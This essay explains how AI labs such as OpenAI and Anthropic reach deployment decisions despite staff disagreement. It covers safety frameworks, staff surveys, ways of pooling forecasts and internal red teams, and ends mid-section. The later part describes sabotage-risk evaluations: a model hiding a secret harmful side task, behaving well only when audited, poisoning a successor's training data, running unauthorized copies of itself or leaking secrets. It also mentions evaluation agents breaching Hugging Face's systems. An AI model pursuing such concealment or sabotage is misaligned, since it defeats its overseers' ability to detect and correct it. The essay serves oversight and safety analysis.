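# How AI labs turn staff disagreement about risk into deployment decisions

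## What labs decide before a release, and what their staff disagree about

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Before a lab releases a new model, its staff have to judge how much harm the model could do and whether its safeguards will hold, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Employees often disagree about all of this, but the company must still release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

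The written rules for these decisions are mostly in safety frameworks, policies that set out how a lab assesses severe risks and what it must do before developing or deploying a model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed. The frameworks deal with extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

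### From training to release

Work on a release starts during training, when engineers save successive versions of the model that testers can try. Capability tests measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. The company sets scores for its automated tests in advance. A model that reaches those scores may have crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability described in OpenAI's framework that calls for stronger safeguards or further review. If doubt remains, OpenAI can order a slower "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

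Next, staff test the safeguards by trying to defeat them: the model's training to refuse, the filters that screen requests and answers, the monitoring of accounts, and the limits on who gets access. They then write up the results. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. A Safeguards Report lists the protections against each route to severe harm, the evidence for those protections, and an estimate of residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

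Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months, colleagues criticise the draft, and the top executives rule on it. Each new model also gets a system card, which describes the company's tests and its reasons for release. Because the Risk Report follows a fixed schedule, the fullest argument about a model's risk can appear months after people start using it, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed.

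After the write-up, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of internal leaders, makes a recommendation. It can back the deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. Executives then make the decision. After release, the company watches for misuse and for signs that a safeguard has failed, which can reopen the decision.

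OpenAI repeated this cycle several times before releasing its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after agents running a hacking evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. It made Astra generally available on 3 September.

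"Deployment decision" can refer to several choices, and the choice about internal use often comes first. Before OpenAI's staff could widely use Astra as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment evaluations that could block it and then go through a period of restricted use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For some models internal use is the only deployment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an Anthropic system called Model 2 that the company has no plans to ship. A lab can also limit access. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend it to more defenders later. Labs can delay training as well as release. Withdrawal means taking back access that people already have, and it can also happen inside a company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development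 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, then cleared them one workload at a time.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two people who both say "we should not release this yet" may have different objections, and a remedy that resolves one can be useless for the other.

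Some disputes are about facts, such as whether a model can do a particular task. Suppose one biologist thinks a novice could follow a model's instructions for making a toxin, and another is sure the novice would fail at the purification step. They can find out by having novices try to make a harmless substitute in a laboratory. The dispute over Astra's abilities was also factual, and further testing settled it within a month. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts run the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found new vulnerabilities and turned them into working attacks.

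It is easier for tests to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) said on its policy updates page in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. When the evidence can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, the dispute becomes one about how to act without knowing.

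Other disputes are about whether safeguards will hold. An engineer might report that a filter stops 99 dangerous requests in 100. A colleague on the red team, the people assigned to attack the model and its protections, might reply that a patient attacker will keep trying until a request gets through. More testing also helps with these disputes, but it has to be adversarial and continue as attackers adapt to what the lab builds. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer could read that as a large improvement or as a failure rate of about one in twelve. OpenAI ran much of this testing without the model's outer layers of protection, so neither reading measures the risk to the public. Backup layers, a small first group of users and close monitoring are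 often more useful for this kind of dispute than another round of the same test.

A third group of disputes is about how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit, which is a question of values. Suppose two executives agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance of enabling a serious attack over the next year and that it would speed up vaccine research. They could still disagree about whether to release it, and more measurement would not settle the disagreement. The frameworks leave this judgement largely open. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without a numerical limit, and Anthropic commits to explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

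Competition makes the question of values harder. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. Part of that argument is a forecast about rivals, which evidence could support or undermine. But a person might accept the forecast and still think a company should not impose a large risk on the public just because someone else would have. Someone with the authority to decide has to settle that disagreement and give reasons, unless the company agreed on a limit before anyone knew which product it would delay.

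Last, staff disagree about whether the team followed the policy. Suppose a rule requires tests on the final version of a model and the team tested one from two weeks earlier. The team thinks the difference is trivial, but a colleague thinks the team broke the rule. The remedy is to check the record, get a ruling from someone outside the team, and rewrite the rule if it was unclear. Anthropic found disputes of this kind in the first year of its policy. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and changed a test when its policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. It judged the risk from all of these to be minimal. That may well be right, but low risk doesn't settle whether the company followed its policy.

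Astra also raised the question of whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. The 2025 text calls for the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. Whether this complied depends on how the rule is read, which further tests of Astra would not settle. One could argue that the new controls were the required safeguards, that the rule did not yet apply because OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, only failed to rule it out, or that a partial pause does not count as a halt.

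Real arguments mix the four kinds of disagreement, and people tend to present one kind as another because "we need more tests" is easier to say in a meeting than "I would not take this risk for this product". It helps to ask each person which test result would change their recommendation. If they cannot name one, the disagreement is probably not about facts.

### False alarms and misses

A company can err by stopping a safe release, which is a false alarm, or by allowing a dangerous one, which is a miss. The decision depends on a factual question, the probability *p* that the release is dangerous, and on value judgments about how large the loss would be from a miss (*M*) or a false alarm (*F*). The expected loss is *p* × *M* from releasing and (1 − *p*) × *F* from stopping. Stopping therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

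Suppose two reviewers agree that *p* is 5%. The first thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so she would stop any release with a risk above 1%. The second thinks it is nine times as bad, which puts his limit at 10%, so he votes to release while she votes to stop. Better tests would settle their disagreement only if they moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%. The formula is crude because nobody can estimate the harm of a catastrophe with much confidence, and because it leaves out limited access, an attractive compromise that reduces the expected harm from both kinds of error.

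With a given test, a stricter cut-off produces fewer misses but more false alarms. The safeguards on a released model involve the same trade-off. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The company made a similar choice for its own research, where staff should pause any activity that triggers a top-priority monitoring alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

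The two errors also differ in how visible they are. Everyone in the company can see a delay and the sales or research time lost to it, but nobody finds out whether an unreleased model would have been safe. A missed risk may stay hidden until someone exploits it. Staff who learn only from experience will therefore tend to remember what the company lost by being cautious. Written rules can add to this bias. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy required very costly measures or even a pause at each higher threshold, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

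### Advice, veto and decision

People with objections also have different powers. An adviser can give the decision-maker new information. Someone with a veto can stop a release that others support but usually cannot order one. The decision-maker chooses among the options and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf.

A group's title is a poor guide to which of these powers it has. OpenAI's SAG only gives advice, which executives may reject or decide without, though its name suggests a gatekeeper. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a committee of its board has a stronger power and can delay a release until it sees safety concerns resolved. A group can also hold a veto for years without using it, so its formal powers are little evidence of how often an objection prevails.

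### What outsiders can see

Most of this deliberation happens in private. OpenAI's August and September 2026 posts on Astra give the company's conclusions and much of the evidence, but don't say who inside the company disagreed or what they wanted instead. Outsiders have to piece the process together from documents and testimony, which can mislead them in different ways.

Frameworks record what a company intends to do, and they change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a critic can easily judge a decision by a rule that was not in force when it was made. Labs may also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

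System cards contain far more about tests, but the company selects and describes those tests, often under the pressure of a launch. The cards may also change after release. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Later that month, it corrected a set of health scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation.

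Risk reports make an overall argument, which makes them more useful but may also make them more persuasive than the evidence warrants. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, had to be clarified after three days because the red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The evaluation group METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Redactions left readers of the public version with less evidence to judge that finding. The public also rarely sees internal criticism, though Anthropic did release *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with a review by two of its own staff.

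Press accounts can reveal what companies would have left out, but reporters work fast and focus on the headline finding. Most coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report led with a raised estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The Next Web thought the more serious disclosure came further into the document, where Anthropic reported an eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Press accounts also contain small errors. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed persuasion among the risk areas in OpenAI's framework, sixteen months after OpenAI had moved it out.

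Court records are valuable because they can contain private messages and sworn testimony. But lawyers choose them to win a case, and the records often become public long after the events, when the people and the rules have changed. Former employees can describe meetings that no document covers, but each saw only part of the company, and only until they left. Those who left in protest have more reason to speak than those who thought the process worked. Contracts may also keep some of them quiet. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. With other companies, a reader has to find out what former employees signed before treating their silence as agreement.

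## Staff surveys and internal forecasts: combining many judgements into one

When tests can no longer show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a lab can ask the people who work with the model every day. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about one such threshold, which a model reaches if it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Such a model might speed up the development of its successors so much that nobody could check them for danger in time. Under the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, if a model crossed this threshold, the company had to argue that the model was aligned or monitored well enough not to pose an unacceptable risk by pursuing its own goals. Three of Anthropic's system cards describe the surveys in enough detail to show how the company turned a range of opinions into one finding.

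### The surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, then said whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic would consider this capability threshold ruled out if fewer than half said yes and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Nobody said yes, although two people called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate was a 100% boost, or twice as much work done. The survey supported the automated tests, on which the model had just reached the scores above which Anthropic could no longer rule out the threshold from tests alone.

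Three months later the survey had become the main evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer useful, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says the company's finding "rests primarily" on the answers of 16 staff. Anthropic now included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged the drawback that people who use a model less know less about it.

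Anthropic now asked staff to forecast whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs) had a better than even chance of letting Opus 4.6 fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It set no cut-off this time, but expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of the company's research areas.

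Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. Several had given other answers that fitted badly with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. After talking to them, Anthropic concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

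The survey in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, had 18 respondents. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, but this time it didn't. The survey also mattered less because Anthropic's new policy had replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a much higher one. To meet it, a model would have to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of it into one. The decision rested on a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who carries out the policy. The RSO drew on conversations with employees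 and on watching how research was going.

Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show others the basis for this judgement. It tried to do so by publishing examples of the model's mistakes, including a technical tutorial in which a user had to catch four factual errors. It was also less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The share of staff who thought a replacement was at least 50% likely barely changed between the two 2026 surveys, from 5 in 16 (31%) to 5 in 18 (28%), even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview an unusually large jump in ability. Staff may have become stricter, or the second group may have been more sceptical, but the samples are too small to determine which. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had set a limit on yes answers of half of those asked. Five would not have reached that limit in either 2026 survey, so the follow-up on Opus 4.6 was not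 needed to stay under it. The follow-up mainly affected how much disagreement a reader of the headline result could see.

### What critics made of the Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) reused the Opus 4.6 survey as evidence that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026), which had already reviewed other parts of Anthropic's case for the model, found several faults in how the company had used the survey.

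One problem was a counting error in the Risk Report, which stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered. Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the Risk Report. METR expected these to correct the count and make clear that staff had considered only "modest" improvements in scaffolding and tools, and it wrote a second version of its review on that basis.

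The more serious problem was the choice of answers. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so somebody who thought the chance was 2% ticked the same box as somebody who thought it was 45%. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk that nobody at the company would want to take. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, went further, arguing that even a 10% chance should count as reaching the threshold, because Anthropic was supposed to rule the ability out and had only found it unlikely. He has a point. Deciding how much doubt to tolerate is a value judgement, and Anthropic made it when it put the line at 50%, before anyone filled in the form.

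METR also worried about the wording. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Both could nudge staff towards a low answer. A personal message to those who had given a high answer could do the same, though METR called this problem minor. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, but they gave no reason to expect strong pressure. Mowshowitz was more suspicious and wondered whether the conversations had reminded people how important it was not to say yes.

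Even without any pressure, staff may be poor judges of what AI does for their work. METR drew this lesson from its own experiments, including a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers did real tasks with and without AI tools. Afterwards, the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when using them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of today's models. But the trial is a good reason to be wary of the productivity estimates in Anthropic's surveys.

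METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from months of use when it decided to release the model. Based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

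Mowshowitz quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that relying on such a survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy, and that the original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. Anthropic had already limited the harm a wrong survey result could do by promising, in November 2025, to write a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model beyond Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on a difficult call about the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 shortly after launch. These reports covered the danger that a model might pursue its own goals, but did less to address the danger that AI progress as a whole might become too fast to manage.

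### Three averages, three answers

If Anthropic had followed METR's advice and let staff give percentages, it would have needed a rule for pooling them into a single probability.

The method a company uses to combine its reviewers' estimates can determine whether a release goes ahead. Suppose three reviewers put the chance that a release is dangerous at 1%, 5% and 40%, and the company stops any release above 10%. The mean is about 15%, so the company stops the release. The median, or middle value, is 5%, so the release goes ahead. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 2 to 3. Multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root gives about 0.071. Dividing this by 1.071 converts it back to a probability of 6.6%, so the release also goes ahead under this method.

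The three methods also react differently when one person becomes more extreme:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5% | 1.5% |

The mean makes sense if each reviewer has a different theory of how things could go wrong, and the company thinks the theories are equally likely to be right. It counts the estimates of a worried minority. But one careless answer of 80% can stop a release.

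The median protects against careless answers, but it also discards a specialist's knowledge. If the person who answered 40% is the only virologist surveyed and the question is about viruses, her expertise will have little effect on the median.

One advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it doubles when new evidence doubles everybody's odds, so it makes no difference whether the group pools before or after seeing the evidence. The last row of the table shows its weakness. One very confident optimist can lower the result a lot, and an answer of exactly zero makes the whole estimate zero. This seems wrong for decisions about catastrophes, since one complacent reviewer can cancel everyone else's concern.

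The choice between median and mean has already mattered in Anthropic's data. Its rule for Opus 4.5 required the median productivity boost to be below threefold. The median was 100%, or double the original output, so the model met the rule. It would have failed if the rule had used the mean, which was 220%, or 3.2 times the original output. For Opus 4.6, the estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 people gave a figure, removing one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%.

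All three methods go wrong when people have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two testers both start from a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, then each finds something the other hasn't seen and moves to 40%. Any average of their estimates is 40%. But each finding multiplied the odds by six, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3. If the findings are independent, together they multiply the odds by 36, and the probability should be 80%. If both testers had read the same memo, 40% would be right. A company that collects only the numbers can't tell these cases apart, so it needs to collect people's reasons as well. It should also choose its averaging rule before anyone sees the estimates, so that nobody can pick the rule that gives the result they want.

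### Colleagues who make the same mistakes

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. But colleagues at one company use the same tools, read the same internal documents and answer the same questionnaire, so many of their errors are similar and do not cancel out.

If *n* people make errors of similar size, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, then their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. Sixteen people count as 16 if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only about three (16 / 5.5) if the correlation is 0.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but it is not extreme for people who work together.

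METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, but the formula suggests that this would help little. At a correlation of 0.3, adding another hundred colleagues raises the effective number only from 2.9 to 3.3, and no number of people can raise it above 3.4. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective number for the original 16 people to more than six. Including infrastructure and maintenance staff, as Anthropic did, probably helped more than doubling the number of heavy users would have. People from outside the company would lower the correlation further, but they would need time with an unreleased model to form an informed opinion.

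A bias that everyone shares is even worse, because averaging can't remove it. If the wording of the Opus 4.6 survey lowered every answer slightly, the average of a thousand answers would still have been too low by the same amount.

Averaging also loses useful information when people disagree for some reasons, such as working in different areas. Anthropic asked the Opus 4.6 respondents about replacing an entry-level researcher in their own domain. If the five who did not say "unlikely" all worked in the same area, they may have been right about that area while the other eleven were right about theirs. An average would not describe any of these areas, but a list of the areas where respondents said yes would show Anthropic where automation was arriving first.

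### The Delphi method

In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method, which lets experts exchange reasons without the pressure of a meeting. Each expert answers alone. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the arguments for them, without names, and the experts answer again. This continues until the answers stop changing, and the facilitator usually reports the median. Anonymity lets experts disagree with their boss privately and change their minds without losing face.

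In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest initial estimate was 100 times the lowest, but by the end of the experiment that ratio had fallen to about two.

People can agree and still be wrong. In a 1999 review of the experimental research, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods. The main danger is that people move towards the middle answer simply because it is in the middle. A facilitator can reduce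 this by circulating the reasons behind the most extreme answers and by reporting the spread of opinion from the first round as well as the last.

Like a Delphi survey, Anthropic's follow-up on Opus 4.6 gave people a chance to reconsider. But it was not anonymous, and Anthropic contacted only the people who had given the more worrying answers. That can skew the result even if nobody felt pressured. Suppose one of the five high answers and two of the eleven low answers came from misreading the question. Checking only the high answers changes the number of high answers from five to four, while checking everyone changes it to six. For a Delphi round, Anthropic would have sent all 16 people a clearer definition of the threshold, the anonymous spread of answers and the best arguments on each side, then asked them all again. With so few people, this need not take more than a few days.

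### Prediction markets inside companies

Companies can also let employees bet in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if something happens, such as a product shipping by the end of June. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by trading against it, so people who know more or feel more certain can have more influence on the result than they would in a survey.

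Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets of this kind at Google, at Ford and at a third company they did not name, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). They had reason to expect poor results, since few employees took part, the prizes were small and some traders might have had motives other than accuracy. The markets nevertheless did better than the forecasts of experts at all three companies, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. (Squaring the errors means that large misses count for much more than small ones.)

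The markets' clearest fault was optimism at Google, where employees overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company. This bias faded over time, as traders with more experience and better records bet against it and weaker traders left. In an earlier paper on the Google markets, published in 2009, Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that new employees bet on the optimistic side and that the bias was stronger on days when the company's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike, so the problem of shared errors applies here too.

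An AI lab has good reason to take the Google results seriously, because it may be growing fast and many of its staff may own shares in it. Its employees could well be too optimistic about whether a safeguard will be ready on time, and a market would correct this only after they had lost enough bets to learn from. Everyone who trades can also see the price, so hundreds of people could learn where to look for a weakness from a sudden jump in the price of "red team breaks the biological weapons filter", a problem ordinary companies rarely face.

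Prediction markets are most useful for questions that will have a clear answer within weeks or months. A lab could ask whether a safeguard will be ready by the launch date, whether a new model will score above a certain threshold, or how many serious jailbreaks users will report in the first month.

### A forecast that came due

In February 2026, Anthropic itself expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the entry-level researcher threshold. Nobody can score this prediction properly, because the new policy replaced the threshold within weeks. This is a common problem with forecasts about capability thresholds.

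Later events suggest that the concern was justified. METR had objected in its review that full automation was the wrong thing to rule out, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the coding, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's models had been low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

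METR reached this view with much better evidence than a survey, because Anthropic gave it extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase.

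This is more consistent with Anthropic's view than it first appears. If AI caused most but not all of a doubling in speed, then AI alone raised the speed to between 1.5 and 2 times what it was before. The threshold Anthropic had described in April was roughly a doubling due to AI, so the best estimate was close to the threshold and the plausible range included values on both sides. In that situation, the rule for acting on an uncertain estimate matters more than how the company averages opinions.

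Researchers still disagreed about what the data meant after the data improved. METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. Outsiders can't easily form their own view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The difficulty of interpreting the evidence will persist even as testing improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

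METR's access to information had grown since the spring. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February report, and of the lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For the November assessment, METR describes only a right for Anthropic to redact.

### Forecasting a disaster that must never happen

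People become better forecasters by finding out when they were wrong. But labs aim to prevent the harms that safety frameworks cover, and if they succeed, no such harm will occur to show forecasters their mistakes.

A clean record is also weak evidence about whose forecast is right. Suppose one employee thinks each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks it is 0.1%. The chance of getting through 100 releases without a catastrophe is 37% if the first is right and 90% if the second is. 100 safe releases would therefore favour the second estimate by only about two and a half to one. The company would need around 300 to be 95% confident that the risk per release was below 1%, and by then its models would have little in common with those at the start.

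When a company acts on a warning, it becomes hard to tell whether the warning was right. If a reviewer predicts that attackers will get past a filter and the company strengthens it, no attack succeeds, and the reviewer may seem to have raised a false alarm. Betting has the same problem. If a high price on "serious attack after release" leads the company to cancel the release, the bet never pays out. Betting also suits rare disasters poorly, since few people would tie up money for years to correct a price from 1% to 0.1%, and winnings might matter little after a real catastrophe.

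Labs may respond by avoiding numbers. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" but said that the probabilities were hard to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. This is more honest than a made-up figure. But people can agree on the wording and still disagree about the risk, because one may read "very low" as one in a hundred and another as one in a hundred thousand.

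It often helps to break the disaster into steps. Suppose two reviewers put the yearly chance of a serious attack at 0.1% and 1%. When they write out their reasoning, both see a 10% chance that a capable group tries, and a 20% chance that the model's help would be decisive if the group got past the filter. They differ only on the chance that the group would get past it, which the first reviewer puts at 5% and the second at 50%. The lab can test that step without a real attack by paying skilled people to attack the filter for a month, and both reviewers can predict the result beforehand. Over time, the lab learns whose predictions about safeguards tend to be right.

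Near misses also provide some evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation, everyone who had estimated how well OpenAI contained its tests learned something about how accurate their estimate was.

None of this makes the final number reliable. Someone with an excellent record of forecasting jailbreaks may know nothing about how often terrorist groups try to make weapons. Multiplying the probabilities of each step covers only the routes to disaster that somebody thought of, so the result will tend to be too low. A lab can partly correct for this by asking each person to add an estimate for everything missing from the list, although that estimate will be the hardest to check.

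## Internal critics: red teams, stress-testing teams and expert testers

A forecast shows how worried someone is, but a company also needs to know what worries them and whether they are right. Some labs therefore appoint people to look for problems. At Anthropic, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team criticises the company's written arguments that its models are safe. At OpenAI, experienced staff try out each new model before launch, and red teams attack the most capable ones. Such critics are most useful when they have a specific argument to attack and somebody has to act on what they find.

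### Giving critics a target

Suppose an engineer tells a meeting that she doesn't trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Nobody there knows how much the case for release depends on the chain of thought, so they may acknowledge her concern without acting on it. If the company has written its case as a series of claims, with the evidence for each, she can point to the claim she thinks is wrong, and her colleagues can see which other claims depend on it.

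Anthropic (2025) built its pilot sabotage report in this way. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would, on its own initiative, take harmful actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made three general claims about the model. It was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, though it might still misbehave in rare situations.

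Anthropic listed the evidence for each claim and asked whether the model could have faked it. To test whether Opus 4 could hide its actions, for example, staff gave it an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete in secret. When allowed to reason in writing first, the model could not keep the side task out of its reasoning. Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's full ability on such tests. A critic who doubts the claim could therefore look for prompts that make the model better at hiding.

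Some of the claims also support others. Much of the evidence about the model's goals came from an audit before release, and a model with bad goals might behave well if it recognises that it is being audited. Anthropic answered that the audit included hundreds of simulated situations, and that Opus 4 was too poor at covering its tracks to fool the testers in all of them. Undermining the claim about covering tracks therefore also weakens the claim about goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an outside critique, did this by arguing that a model might hide a goal without ever reasoning about it in writing.

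Anthropic then examined nine ways a model could do damage, such as poisoning its successors' training data or running copies of itself inside the company without permission. For each, it estimated how much reassurance came from the limits of the model's abilities, from its apparent goals and from monitoring. Anthropic was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of company secrets, which it also considered the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

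But whoever writes a safety case chooses its claims, and a critic may think something is missing. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic explicitly claimed that its list of dangers was sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026) rejected this claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that a company's success against eight dangers it prepared for is a poor guide to how it would cope with one it did not foresee. No test can settle that objection, but it is easier to discuss once the company has made the claim explicit.

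### The pilot report and its reviewers

Bowman, Wagner and two colleagues concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. They gave no number because they thought the routes to disaster were too poorly understood for them to agree on one. They finished their main draft on 20 August 2025 and sent it to METR and to the Stress-Testing Team, for which Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a review.

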